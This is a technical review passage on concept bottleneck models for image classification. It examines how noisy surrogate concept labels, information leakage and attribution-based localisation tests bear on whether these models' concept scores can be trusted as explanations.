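*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* reports much lower concept scores for what appear to be the same models. For example, it gives Label-free CBM 0.31 on Shapes3d, not 0.72, and LaBo 0.25 on the birds, not 0.66. It also calls its measure the area under the ROC curve, but that would make most of the concept scores worse than guessing. The figures make more sense as areas under the precision-recall curve, where guessing gives a value equal to the share of "yes" labels, which is 14% on Shapes3d and 20% on the birds. On that reading, the results in both papers show that the concept scores are better than guessing in most cases but much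 worse than those of a model trained on human labels.

Even a score that ranks images well can mislead someone who reads it as a probability. Debole and colleagues also measured calibration error, which is zero if concepts with a score of 80% are present 80% of the time, and likewise for other scores. LaBo's error was between 0.77 and 0.89 on the four datasets, which is unsurprising because CLIP's dot products aren't designed to be probabilities. Label-free CBM had errors between 0.14 and 0.40, and VLG-CBM between 0.23 and 0.42. The model trained on human labels did no better than these two, with errors between 0.32 and 0.41. Poor calibration therefore occurs even without surrogate labels, and a "red breast" score of 0.9 can't be read as a 90% chance in any of these models.

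### CLIP and the colours of birds

In *Improving Concept Alignment in Vision-Language Concept Bottleneck Models*, Selvaraj, Guo and colleagues (2024) compared CLIP's raw scores with human labels for all 312 attributes in CUB, the 18 concepts in RIVAL and the 85 animal attributes in AwA2. They then added a small layer to correct CLIP's scores and trained it on a few labelled images per class.

| | Birds | RIVAL | Animals |
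|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP's scores: concept accuracy | 24.4% | 58.9% | 49.0% |
| CLIP's scores: class accuracy | 75.8% | 95.6% | 90.1% |
| Corrected scores: concept accuracy | 63.5% | 77.5% | 81.1% |
| Corrected scores: class accuracy | 81.5% | 98.5% | 93.2% |

The concept accuracy of 24% is probably the share of an image's true attributes that appear among the attributes CLIP scores highest for that image. Most of CUB's labels are "no", so ordinary agreement with them would be this low only if CLIP marked most attributes as present. These percentages are therefore best compared only with one another.

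The correction raised concept accuracy by 39 percentage points on the birds and class accuracy by less than six. Before the correction, the model identified three birds in four even though its scores were mostly wrong about the attributes. Part of the gain in concept accuracy may come from the training method, which pushes images of the same class towards the same concept scores. That would improve accuracy on any labels that people assigned to whole classes.

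The same method improved scores for blood cells, where experts care about the individual attributes. It raised the attribute accuracy of PLIP, a CLIP-style model for pathology images, from 42.6% to 64.2%, close to the 66.1% of an ordinary network.

Selvaraj and colleagues found that CLIP tended to attribute a bird's main colour to its other parts, so a mostly yellow bird with black wings would get a high score for "yellow wing". Systematic mistakes like this are worse than occasional random ones because a concept layer can learn them. If the training labels include "yellow wing" for every yellow bird, a layer that responds to yellow birds will fit those labels very well.

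### A classifier that cannot adapt

In nearly all of these models, the label predictor learns from the concept scores it will later receive. If "red" and "blue" swapped places in the concept layer, training would swap their weights, and class accuracy would stay the same. To prevent this adjustment, Schmalwasser and colleagues replaced the trained label predictor with a fixed classifier that applies the correct rule from concepts to classes. Given the true concepts, it would classify every image correctly, so any mistakes come from the concept scores.

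The researchers used the computer-drawn Elements images, whose concepts are all known exactly. Each image in the task shows one object with a shape, a colour and a texture, such as a red striped square, and belongs to one of 36 classes. The backbone was a small network they had trained to identify the same kinds of objects in images containing several objects.

The table gives results for concept layers trained on four sets of labels. For the top row, the researchers flipped a random 25% of the true labels. DINOv3 and CLIP supplied labels by matching images with text.

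| Method and source of labels | Concept scores match training labels | Concept scores match true labels | Class accuracy, trained label predictor | Class accuracy, fixed classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label-free CBM, true labels with 25% flipped | 75% | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| Label-free CBM, CLIP | 79% | 56% | 99% | 54% |
| Label-free CBM, DINOv3 | 85% | 58% | 100% | 78% |
| VLG-CBM, Grounding DINO | 74% | 85% | 100% | 4% |

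The four models look equally good with a trained label predictor, but VLG-CBM's accuracy drops to 4% with the fixed classifier, and random guessing would get about 3%. Its concept scores contain the information needed to identify every object, but a person who interpreted them by their concept names would almost always get the object wrong.

VLG-CBM's concept scores nevertheless match the true labels 85% of the time. Each object has only one shape, one colour and one texture, so most of the true labels are "no". If the 36 classes are all the possible combinations, there must be at least ten concepts, and a layer that always output "no" would be right at least 70% of the time. The fixed classifier has to get the shape, colour and texture right together, which is much harder, so it can fail completely even when concept accuracy is 85%.

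The fixed classifier can fail when one concept's scores rank the images correctly but are all too high, since every object might then count as "red". A label predictor could correct this offset without using any hidden information about the class. The 4% figure is therefore evidence that the scores can't be taken literally, but it doesn't measure how much information they contain about each concept.

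The researchers also compared the direction of each concept's weights with the direction they get from true labels. The cosine similarity was close to zero for all four models in the table, including the one that scored 98%. A low similarity is weak evidence against a concept layer, because a model can score well despite it when the backbone features don't vary in every direction. For example, if the features of every image have the form (s, 0), the weights (1, 0) and (1, 50) both give each image a score of s, although the cosine between them is 0.02.

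The 4% result on Elements is not a good guide to performance on ordinary photographs. Elements images show plain shapes on a white background, while Grounding DINO learned from natural photographs, and Schmalwasser and colleagues attribute its poor detection to this difference. The surrogate labels were also poor on Shapes3d, whereas VLG-CBM's concept scores for birds had an AUROC of 0.91.

The objection explains why the detector's labels were bad, but class accuracy was still 100%, so a user with only class labels would have seen no errors. Such failures also occur on real images. VLG-CBM's concept scores were no better than guessing on the skin lesions, which are real medical images.

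### Why the pattern of the errors matters

The model trained on randomly flipped labels did much better than the one trained on CLIP's, although a quarter of its labels were wrong. Schmalwasser and colleagues explain this with a short derivation. Take one concept and a linear concept layer. Let ĉ be its output for an image, c̃ the surrogate label and c* the true label. With squared error or the usual yes-or-no loss, the slope of the average loss with respect to the weight on backbone feature z_j is proportional to

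average of (ĉ − label) × z_j

Training on surrogate labels ends when this slope is zero for every feature, with c̃ as the label. To see whether the same weights also suit the true labels, put c* in its place and split the result into two parts:

average of (ĉ − c*) z_j = average of (ĉ − c̃) z_j + average of (c̃ − c*) z_j

The first part on the right is zero because training has finished. The remaining part is the average product of the label error, c̃ − c*, and the feature. If this average is zero for every feature, the weights are also the best possible for the true labels, because the loss is convex and so is lowest where its slope is zero. If the average is nonzero for any feature, training on the true labels would have given different weights.

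The researchers give the example of a model that answers "boat" whenever it sees water. To put invented numbers on it, take 200 photographs, half of them with water, and suppose that 40 photographs in each half show a boat. The backbone has one feature for boats and one for water. Two sets of labels each contain 60 errors:

- The random labels flip 30% of the true labels, in equal proportions for every kind of photograph.
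- The water labels mark every boat correctly but also say "boat" for the 60 photographs that show water and no boat.

The table gives the scores that a linear concept layer learns from each set by minimising the squared error.

| Photograph | Number | Correct score | Score learned from random labels | Score learned from water labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boat on water | 40 | 1 | 0.7 | 1.3 |
| Boat on land | 40 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
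| Water, no boat | 60 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Land, no boat | 60 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

With the random labels, errors are equally common in photographs with and without water, so the water feature doesn't help the layer predict the labels. Every photograph with a boat still scores higher than every photograph without one. With the water labels, the errors all occur in photographs with water, so the layer gives water a large weight and scores a photograph of an empty lake higher than one of a boat on a trailer.

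The example also shows that flipped labels don't quite meet the condition in the derivation. Their errors cancel for the water feature but not for the boat feature, because labels can miss a boat only in photographs that contain one and can falsely report a boat only in photographs that don't. This pulls the scores together, from 1 and 0 to 0.7 and 0.3. Schmalwasser and colleagues treat random flips as errors that cancel, but although the flips preserve the ranking of the scores, they change their size. Label-free CBM standardises its scores, so the shrinkage hardly matters, and 98% is about what we would expect. Flipping half the labels, though, would shrink the scores to a single value, and the concept would be lost.

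This makes the size of the label error a poor predictor of the harm it causes. For instance, we can't tell from Debole and colleagues' results on Shapes3d how much of the harm came from the number of wrong labels and how much from their pattern.

### Measuring how systematic the errors are

Schmalwasser and colleagues measured the pattern by correlating each concept's label errors with each backbone feature. On Elements, the errors of CLIP, DINOv3 and Grounding DINO had many statistically significant correlations with the features, even after correcting for the large number of tests. Random flips had almost none, presumably because no single feature tracked a concept closely.

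The same contrast appears in the first 50 CUB concepts, so systematic errors are not limited to drawn shapes. But some of these apparent errors may be correct labels, because CUB's human labels can include attributes that aren't visible in a particular photograph.

The researchers suggest using the average size of the correlations to choose between labelling models. Grounding DINO was the best of the three on Elements by this criterion, but the fixed classifier ranked them in the opposite order, with Grounding DINO last.

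| Source of labels | Average correlation of errors with features | Class accuracy, fixed classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Grounding DINO | 0.142 | 4% |
| CLIP | 0.152 | 54% |
| DINOv3 | 0.155 | 78% |

The correlations are so close that their order may mean little, and VLG-CBM differs from Label-free CBM in its training as well as its labels. The average also leaves out the size of the errors and gives equal weight to features that a concept layer needs and features it could do without. The derivation requires the product of error and feature to be zero for every feature, so a strong link between the error and one feature can do more harm than weak links with many.

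The measure is also limited in practice because calculating the label errors requires the true labels, and anyone who has those for the whole dataset doesn't need surrogate ones. A user could still label a sample of images by hand and look for patterns in the errors on that sample.

### Concepts learned on other datasets

A concept layer can also be wrong even when every label is correct. In post-hoc models, concept directions often come from separate example images, which may look different from the task images. Schmalwasser and colleagues tested this on Elements by training post-hoc models on four sources of examples, all with true labels.

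| Source of the example images | Concept accuracy on those images | Concept accuracy on the task | Class accuracy, trained label predictor | Class accuracy, fixed classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The task itself | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Several objects, all with the concept | 100% | 70% | 100% | 99% |
| Several objects, at least one with the concept | 82% | 89% | 100% | 85% |
| Abstract patterns | 98% | 77% | 100% | 21% |

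A layer that learned "striped" from abstract patterns recognises stripes almost perfectly in other patterns, but not on a small square. Neither its accuracy on held-out images from the same collection nor the accuracy of the trained label predictor would reveal this failure.

In the second row, the fixed classifier is nearly perfect although concept accuracy is only 70%. This is probably because several striped objects produce a higher "striped" score than one does, so the score for a single object falls below the cut-off for "yes" even though "striped" is still the highest-scoring texture. The lower score does little harm to the prediction of a model with soft concepts, but it would mislead a person who read the scores as yes or no.

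To detect such problems without concept labels for the task, the researchers use a result from the theory of transferring classifiers between datasets. Leaving out two terms that they treat as constant or negligible, it says

error on the task ≤ error on the example images + d/2

where d measures how different the two sets of images look to the backbone. They estimate d by training a linear classifier to tell the two sets apart from their features. If it is wrong a fraction ε of the time, then

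d ≈ 2(1 − 2ε)

When the classifier can only guess, ε is 0.5 and d is zero, so the concepts should transfer well. When it is wrong 10% of the time, d is 1.6 and the limit on the error rises by 0.8. When it is never wrong, the limit rises by 1, which is the largest error a yes-or-no concept can have, so the formula guarantees nothing. This will be common in practice, since a network can easily tell most pairs of image collections apart.

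The estimate is more useful for ranking possible sources of examples. Its correlation with the actual loss of concept accuracy was above 0.9 across all pairings of the four Elements sets. Those pairings include sets paired with themselves, where the estimate and the actual loss are both close to zero, which makes a high correlation easier to reach.

To test on real photographs, the researchers paired CUB with Broden, a large collection of images with labelled objects, parts and textures. The correlation was above 0.85, with only two datasets to combine. They had to match concepts by hand, for example "bill" with "beak" and "upperparts" with "body". The theory assumes that a concept means the same thing in both collections. But a bird's body includes its belly and its upperparts don't, so some of the error on the birds may come from the change in definition rather than the change in pictures.

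## Measurements of extra information in the concept scores

Comparing concept scores with true labels can't detect leakage, because a score can leak extra information and still be right every time. Male blackbirds and mynas both have yellow beaks, so a "yellow beak" score of 0.71 for every male blackbird and 0.74 for every myna is correct for both, but a label predictor can use the difference to tell them apart.

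The extra information may also lie in the difference between two scores. *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022) gives the example of a classifier that scores "fur" slightly above "tail" for cats and "tail" slightly above "fur" for dogs. The order of the scores then distinguishes cats from dogs, even though both animals have fur and a tail.

### How leakage came to light

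Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* that leakage can occur even when the concept layer is trained first and then frozen. Early work had blamed leakage on joint training, in which the class loss can push information about the class into the concept scores.

In one experiment, researchers used images of handwritten digits and the task was to classify each digit as odd or even. The only two concepts were "is a 4" and "is a 5", and the researchers removed all images of 4s and 5s. Every concept label was therefore "no", which gives no information about the class, so a classifier given only these labels would be right 50% of the time. A classifier trained on the soft scores from a concept layer that had already been trained was right 69% of the time.

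Mahinpei and colleagues explain that a soft score depends on how far an image lies from the boundary between "yes" and "no", so it still varies among images on the same side. It's not obvious what that boundary means for a network that never saw a 4, but its "is a 4" score did vary in an informative way. The score had a correlation of −0.72 with the direction in which the images differed most, and that direction alone was enough to predict odd or even with 86% accuracy.

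Another of their experiments used artificial data with three mutually exclusive concepts. A network that received the true concept labels predicted the class with 74.5% accuracy. The concept layer picked the right concept only 87.0% of the time, yet a label predictor trained on its scores reached 95.9% accuracy, so the scores must have contained information about the class that the true concept labels didn't. Mapping the scores to the range from 0 to 1 lowered the label predictor's accuracy to 89.5%, so the amount of leakage also depends on design choices unrelated to the concepts.

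### Hard concepts as the first remedy

Since the extra information is in the decimals, the obvious remedy is to remove them. In the hard models that Havasi and colleagues describe, the label predictor trains on true yes-or-no concept labels. For a new image, the model repeatedly draws a yes or no for each concept according to its predicted probability, predicts the class from each set of draws, and averages the predictions. The average still depends on the probabilities, but the label predictor never trained on them, so it could not learn to use extra information in a value such as 0.74.

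Havasi and colleagues give two reasons why hard models are often less accurate. First, the concept list may lack something needed to identify the class, which a soft model can make up for by leaking. They address this by adding a side channel of unnamed yes-or-no units. Second, drawing each concept separately ignores how concepts go together, so one draw may give an animal both fur and scales. They address this by predicting the concepts one after another, each from the image and the concepts already drawn. Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Learning to Explain with Concept Bottleneck Models*, tried to keep soft scores and remove the extra information with Monte-Carlo dropout, which runs a network many times with random units switched off.

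Hard concepts don't guarantee that accuracy comes from meaningful concepts, either. Mahinpei and colleagues drew random boundaries through the space of pixel values and used the side of each boundary an image fell on as a concept. The table shows how well these meaningless concepts predicted whether the digit in an image (0, 1, 6 or 7) was odd or even.

| Random concepts | Hard | Soft |
|---|---|---|
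| 1 | 55.8% | 59.2% |
| 2 | 65.3% | 71.6% |
| 10 | 73.3% | 82.7% |
| 100 | 78.3% | 92.4% |

Accuracy in the soft column approaches the 99% that a network reached directly from the pixels. Srivastava and colleagues' theorem on random directions describes a similar effect. Accuracy in the hard column levels off at 78%, well above guessing, so a long list of hard concepts can classify fairly well even if none of them means anything. This isn't leakage in the sense used here, because a correct yes-or-no answer about a random boundary contains no more information than its label.

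### Measuring leakage in bits

To measure leakage, we need a unit for information about the class. Entropy measures how uncertain the class y is before anyone looks at the concepts:

H(y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y)

With two equally common species, this is one bit, and with 200 it is about 7.6 bits. The mutual information between a concept score c and the class is the average amount by which seeing the score reduces that uncertainty:

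I(c; y) = H(y) − H(y | c)

Parisini and colleagues used these quantities in 2025 to define a score for concepts-task leakage (CTL). With c_j for the score of concept j and c*_j for its true label,

CTL_j = max(0, [I(c_j; y) − I(c*_j; y)] / H(y))

The subtraction is needed because a concept is supposed to contain some information about the class. For example, female blackbirds have brown beaks. If a collection has equal numbers of blackbirds and mynas, and 35% of the blackbirds are female, the true label for "yellow beak" provides about 0.2 bits of information about the species. If the model's score provides 0.5 bits, the leakage is (0.5 − 0.2) / 1 = 0.3.

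A second score measures inter-concept leakage (ICL), which is information about one concept in the score of another:

ICL_ij = max(0, [I(c_i; c_j) − I(c*_i; c*_j)] / √(H(c_i) H(c_j)))

Here the subtraction allows for concepts that really occur together, such as webbed feet and a flat bill. Mahinpei and colleagues had already seen this kind of leakage in data with three independent yes-or-no properties. The class depended on all three, but they gave the model only two as concepts and trained it jointly. Each of the two scores predicted the missing property with an AUROC of about 0.75, instead of the 0.5 expected without leakage. Even with all three properties as concepts, each score predicted the other two with an AUROC of around 0.65.

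According to Moreau and colleagues, Parisini and colleagues traced leakage to causes that include too little training on concept labels, an incomplete concept list and a label predictor of the wrong form for the task. LaBo and Label-free CBM have no true concept labels to train on, and their concept lists are seldom complete. The last cause should matter less for them, because a label predictor that is too simple can distort the concept scores only if the two are trained together, and their scores are fixed before the label predictor is trained.

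### What a concept-by-concept score can miss

CTL compares how much information the concept scores and the true labels give about the class, so it can miss a score that carries the wrong information. Suppose four species, A to D, are equally common and only A and B have yellow beaks. The true "yellow beak" label provides one of the two bits needed to identify the species. If the "yellow beak" score responds to size instead and separates A and C from B and D, it also provides one bit, so CTL is zero even though the score has nothing to do with beaks. Checking concept accuracy as well would reveal the problem, because the score would agree with the true labels only 50% of the time.

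CTL also measures each concept separately. In the cat and dog example, suppose the lighting makes both scores rise and fall together from one photograph to the next. It is then hard to tell the species from either score alone, and both have a CTL near zero, but the difference between them still separates cats from dogs.

Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, proposed a measure that avoids both problems. It takes all the scores together and asks how much they add to the true labels:

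I(y; c | c*) = H(y | c*) − H(y | c, c*)

In the example with four species, the true label leaves one bit of uncertainty, and the mislabelled score removes it, so the measure is one bit.

This quantity is harder to estimate because it involves many numbers at once. Makonnen and colleagues train one classifier to predict the class from the true labels and another to predict it from the labels and scores together, then subtract one average loss from the other. A poor classifier overstates the uncertainty, so the difference can be wrong in either direction. A few estimates were negative, though the true quantity cannot be. They tested the measure only on artificial data in which they controlled the leakage. The estimates generally followed the true trend, most reliably with boosted decision trees (XGBoost) and least reliably with random forests. In a preliminary test on a jointly trained model,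 the estimates fell as the concept loss got more weight, as expected.

Neither measure has been the main one for models guided by language models. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* tested LaBo, Label-free CBM and VLG-CBM with a different procedure:

1. Sort the concepts by how strongly their true labels correlate with the class, weakest first.
2. Train a simple classifier to predict the class from the true labels of the first ℓ concepts, and a second one to predict it from the model's scores for the same concepts.
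3. Subtract the first F1 score from the second, and count a negative difference as zero.
4. Repeat for every ℓ, average the differences, and rescale the average so that the maximum is 1.

If the five attributes least related to gender predict it with an F1 of 0.5 from true labels and 0.9 from the model's scores, the difference at that step is 0.4. On CelebA, the celebrity photographs, leakage was 41% for an ordinary bottleneck model, 42% for LaBo and 92% for VLG-CBM. This fits the earlier CelebA results, in which VLG-CBM predicted gender almost perfectly from concept scores that were only slightly better than guessing. On the CUB birds, leakage occurred mainly in the ordinary model and the LLaVA baseline whose prompt names the species.

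### Why the true labels matter

All of these measures need true concept labels, which most models guided by language models don't have. Using surrogate labels instead can hide the leakage. In the earlier example, a red breast was visible in 90 of the 100 robin photographs and 90 of the 100 bullfinch photographs, so the true label provides no information about the species. The surrogate labels were "yes" for 90 robins and no bullfinches, so they provide about 0.76 bits. A concept layer that copied the surrogate labels exactly would have a CTL of 0.76 against the true labels, but zero against the surrogate ones.

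### CBM-Bench

*CBM-Bench* (Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest comparison so far. For models trained on human concept labels, it measures leakage with CTL, the purity of each concept, where in the image each concept is detected, and how predictions change when concepts are deleted. It uses three datasets: the CUB birds, PartImageNet, which has 40 labelled parts for 158 classes, and Pascal-Part, which has about four concepts per class.

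All the models use a ResNet50 backbone. The three hard models are Havasi and colleagues' design, which predicts concepts one after another, and two versions of a stochastic model that learns which concepts tend to occur together. The others are an ordinary soft model, a concept embedding model (which represents each concept by a vector instead of a single number) and Almudévar and colleagues' Minimal CBM. The table shows class accuracy.

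| Model | Type | Birds | PartImageNet | Pascal-Part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One concept after another | hard | 72% | 9% | 58% |
| Stochastic, first version | hard | 73% | 10% | 70% |
| Stochastic, second version | hard | 73% | 10% | 52% |
| Ordinary | soft | 70% | 71% | 80% |
| Concept embedding | soft | 73% | 75% | 81% |
| Minimal CBM | soft | 74% | 72% | 83% |
| No concepts | – | 73% | 77% | 89% |

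The hard models had almost no leakage on any dataset, while the soft ones leaked on all three. Leakage made little difference to accuracy on the bird dataset, CUB, because its majority-vote labels give the species distinct profiles, from which a hard model can identify most birds. On PartImageNet, a classifier given the true concept labels was only about 12% accurate. The hard models came close to that accuracy, and the soft ones exceeded it by about 60 percentage points.

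Those 60 points are much more striking evidence of leakage than any CTL value. The soft models agreed with the concept labels at least 98% of the time on PartImageNet, so a user who checked only concept accuracy would think that parts explained the predictions. The class accuracies on PartImageNet make it hard to believe that such high concept accuracy limits leakage in the soft models there, as Alshami and colleagues suggest. Small leaks add up, so 40 concepts with an average CTL of only 0.025 could together supply the 7.3 bits needed to identify one of 158 equally common classes.

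Minimal CBM's 72% on PartImageNet is also surprising, because its penalty is meant to remove extra information. The penalty's strength is adjustable, and this setting evidently left much of that information in the scores. In the benchmark, Minimal CBM's concept accuracy on the birds was 72%, compared with about 96% in Almudévar and colleagues' own tests, so its other results may not show the method at its best.

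Purity measures whether each true concept matches one score and no other. For every pair of a true concept and a score, the benchmark computes the variation of information, H(c*_i | c_j) + H(c_j | c*_i), which is zero when each determines the other. It converts this distance into a measure of agreement, subtracts the second-highest agreement from the highest for each true concept, and averages the differences. Hard models had higher purity on every dataset. The comparison may favour them by construction, since a yes-or-no label cannot determine the exact value of a soft score.

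CBM-Bench's leakage tests do not cover LaBo, Label-free CBM or VLG-CBM. CBM-Bench tests five models that need no human concept labels, including Discover-then-Name and SALF-CBM, but it can't calculate leakage or purity for them because it has no true labels for their concepts. For these models, it checks whether the image regions behind a concept look alike, how many concepts a prediction depends on and, for sparse autoencoders, whether two units have nearly the same direction.

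Another of these checks tests whether a concept responds to several unrelated things. It takes the 15 images with the highest scores for the concept, uses DINOv2 features to describe the region responsible for the score in each image, and tests whether the regions fall into clearly separate groups. An older measure, based on written descriptions of the regions, had rated all five models as badly mixed. The new measure found mostly unmixed concepts. Alshami and colleagues count this result in its favour because it agrees with earlier user studies, but this is fairly weak support, since those studies come from the papers that introduced the models.

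### Penalising leakage during training

If leakage can be measured, a model can also train to reduce it. Moreau and colleagues did this in f-CBM, which classifies images with accompanying text. The features from CLIP's image and text networks feed one concept layer, and training adds a third term to the usual class and concept losses:

L_leak = ([I(c_j; y) − I(c*_j; y)] / H(y))²

This penalty is CTL squared, except that it also applies when a score contains too little information about the class. Gradient descent needs a smooth estimate of the mutual information, so the method places a small bell curve over every score in the training data. Adding up the curves shows how common each score is overall and within each class. If scores near 0.74 are much more common among mynas than among birds in general, the estimate rises, and training makes the two distributions more similar. The penalty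 starts at zero and grows during training so that the model can learn the concepts first.

The other change is to the label predictor. f-CBM passes each concept score through a learned curve instead of multiplying it by a weight, then adds up the results for each class. Each pair of concept and class has its own curve, so a person can still plot how any concept affects any class. Moreau and colleagues expected the more flexible predictor to reduce the pressure on the concept layer to carry extra information.

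The table gives results for news articles with photographs, sorted into four topics, and for 15 of the 200 CUB species. "Independent" means the label predictor trained on the concept labels themselves. The Label-free model is an adaptation that trains jointly.

| | News: accuracy | News: CTL | Birds: accuracy | Birds: CTL | Birds, larger CLIP: accuracy | Birds, larger CLIP: CTL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
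| No concepts | 98.5% | – | 91.3% | – | 95.8% | – |
| Independent | 97.3% | 0.027 | 66.2% | 0.032 | 72.3% | 0.025 |
| Label-free, adapted | 98.1% | 0.388 | 69.8% | 0.063 | 76.7% | 0.086 |
| f-CBM | 97.7% | 0.005 | 79.3% | 0.026 | 85.3% | 0.045 |

On the news articles, leakage almost disappears, and accuracy falls by less than one point. For example, early in training the score for "athletic performance" differed between articles on food, music and technology, although these topics have little to do with athletics. By the end, the three distributions were nearly the same. In a separate comparison, adding the penalty reduced CTL from 0.279 to 0.075, and the curves reduced it from 0.208 to 0.145. Inter-concept leakage also fell, although the loss doesn't target it directly.

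The bird results are less clear. Moreau and colleagues say that f-CBM has the lowest leakage by a large margin on every dataset and backbone, but on the bird data the independent model leaked less than f-CBM with the larger CLIP backbone. The text with each bird photograph also paraphrases the photograph's attribute labels, so the model can get many of the concepts from the text instead of the image.

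A more basic problem is that the "true" concept values in these tests are similarity scores from CLIP and, for text, from a sentence model. For the birds, the researchers first trained CLIP further on the human attributes. If CLIP scores "red breast" by recognising robins, the tests count that class information as part of the concept, and the penalty rewards f-CBM for keeping it. The low CTL values therefore show that f-CBM adds little class information to what its annotator's scores already contain.

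The penalty treats concepts one at a time, so it could also leave extra information in their combinations. On the birds, f-CBM beats the independent model by 13 points with either version of CLIP. The gain may come from the curves making better use of legitimate scores, but ruling out extra information in the combinations would require a measure that takes all the scores together.

### Is leakage always harmful?

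The PartImageNet results also show what it can cost to eliminate leakage. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, argues that this cost is normal, because real concept lists are nearly always incomplete. Havasi and colleagues express completeness as the share of the available class information that the concepts contain:

C = I(y; c*) / I(y; c*, x)

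When C is below 1, a model that uses only the concepts can't perform as well as one given the whole image x. Espinosa Zarlenga applies this argument to label-free models too, because they are usually less accurate than black-box networks.

The proposal is to accept "benign" leakage, which has two conditions. The model's internal representation must divide into a part for the named concepts and a remainder R, and the remainder must supply what the concepts lack:

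I(y; R | c*) ≈ I(y; x | c*)

Each concept's effect on the class must also stay in that concept's own part. To encourage this, training adds the class loss computed with every named concept set to its true value. The remainder can then lower this loss only by providing information that the concept labels don't.

Espinosa Zarlenga tested the idea on CUB with only 22 of the 112 concepts, comparing a model that had 500 additional unnamed units and trained with the extra loss to an independent model without those units. The model with unnamed units identified 73.3% of the birds, compared with 47.6% for the independent model, while their concept scores were about equally good, with AUROCs of 0.937 and 0.939. On average, 4.31 of the five largest weights for each species were the same in both models, close to the 4.45 shared by two independent models that differed only in their random starting point.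 When the model with unnamed units trained without the extra loss, the overlap was 2.01.

This is good evidence that a model can use extra information without misusing its named concepts. But the extra information in this experiment passes through a side channel of separate, unnamed units, so a reader can see that they contributed and how much. When extra information is mixed into a concept score, such as 0.74 for "yellow beak", the explanation doesn't separate it from the concept. LaBo and Label-free CBM leak this way, and they don't have the true concept labels that the extra training loss requires.

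Espinosa Zarlenga also argues that the usual measures don't show leaky models to be less interpretable, so claims that they are can't be tested. AUROC can't test them because it only measures whether images with the concept score higher than images without it, as they would with the blackbird and myna scores. The comparison of weights is more informative, and Espinosa Zarlenga reports that the result holds for numbers of top weights besides five. But the comparison doesn't measure how much the 500 unnamed units contribute together. On at least a quarter of all the photographs, the model with unnamed units was right and the independent model was wrong, and a list of familiar concepts would not explain those correct answers.

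Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that leakage can make a model rely on shortcuts and can interfere with human corrections, particularly when new images differ from the training data. The dispute is partly about what the model is for. Someone who mainly wants accurate predictions, with some concepts to inspect, may reasonably prefer 73% accuracy to 48%. But leakage, even if benign, leaves part of the prediction unexplained for someone who wants to know whether the named concepts account for it.

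## Tests of where in the image a concept is detected

A concept score can match the true label and still come from the wrong part of the image. A cardinal is red nearly all over, so a model can correctly predict "red wing" from the crown, the chest or the bird's overall appearance. Ordinary photographs of cardinals won't reveal this, but the score will be wrong for a male scarlet tanager, which has a red body and black wings.

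### Shared labels and correlated concepts

This mistake is likely on CUB because its majority-vote labels are identical for every bird of a species. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, 2026) compared these labels with the original annotations, in which a single crowdworker judged each photograph. They agreed on about 82% of image-concept pairs, and on about 84% when the worker was certain. A model that reported exactly what the workers saw would therefore match about 82% of the training labels, whereas Koh and colleagues' models matched about 97%.

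Part of that difference is noise, since a vote can correct individual workers' errors. But to match labels for parts that are out of view, a model has to recognise the species or infer one part of the bird from another.

Raman and colleagues worked out how well a model can predict a concept from other concepts alone. Suppose it already knows s useful facts, such as whether the crown is red. Each fact holds in at least a fraction β of images, and when it holds, it predicts "red wing" with an error of at most α. Then some predictor that never uses the wing has an error of at most

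α + (1 − β)^s

With α = 0.05, β = 0.3 and s = 10, the limit is 0.05 + 0.03 = 0.08. The second term is the chance that none of the ten facts is true, and it is correct only if the facts are independent, a condition the theorem doesn't state. If the facts were always all true or all false, that chance would be 70%, not 3%. Bird features cluster by species, so the formula may set the limit too low for CUB, but strongly correlated concepts can still substitute for one another.

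### Attribution maps and the energy pointing game

An attribution map estimates how much each pixel contributed to a score. Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, made such maps for bird models trained on the majority-vote labels. Their main method, integrated gradients, gradually turns a baseline image into the photograph and adds up each pixel's effect on the score along the way. They used photographs for which the models had predicted the concept correctly.

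Margeloiu and colleagues tried three attribution methods. The map for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird, and the maps for "leg colour" missed the leg with all three methods. This happened under both joint and independent training. The class loss can't be the only cause, because independent training doesn't use it to train the concept layer. But the evidence is a handful of example pictures, and the researchers suspected that existing attribution methods might be unsuitable for these models.

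The energy pointing game replaces visual inspection with a number. Let A⁺(p) be the attribution of pixel p, with negative values set to zero, and let M(p) be 1 inside the outline of the correct region and 0 outside it. The score is

EPG = Σ M(p) A⁺(p) / Σ A⁺(p)

where both sums run over all pixels. Suppose a map for "red wing" has 2 units of attribution on the wing, 5 on the rest of the bird and 3 on the background. The score is 0.2 if the outline follows the wing, and 0.7 if it follows the whole bird.

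Alshami and colleagues applied this test in CBM-Bench to three hard and three soft models, all trained on human labels. The table gives the range of scores across models for three attribution methods. The bottom row gives the average area of the outlines, which is the score for a map that spreads its attribution evenly over the image.

| | Birds | PartImageNet | Pascal-Part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM, hard models | 34–38% | 14–16% | 6–7% |
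| Grad-CAM, soft models | 26–40% | 11–17% | 6–7% |
| Guided Grad-CAM, all models | 53–68% | 20–23% | 8–10% |
| Input × Gradient, all models | 22–29% | 11–12% | 5–6% |
| Attribution spread evenly | 12% | 7% | 5% |

Concept accuracy was at least 95% in every case except for Minimal CBM on the birds and Pascal-Part. Yet on Pascal-Part, the Grad-CAM and Input × Gradient maps were hardly better than a map spread evenly over the image.

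The small size of the parts partly explains the low scores. Grad-CAM usually works on a network's last grid of features, which for this backbone has 7 × 7 cells, each covering about 2% of the image. Just over half of the Pascal-Part concepts, such as eyes and hooves, cover less than one cell on average, so even a model that used only the eye region to detect an eye would get a low score.

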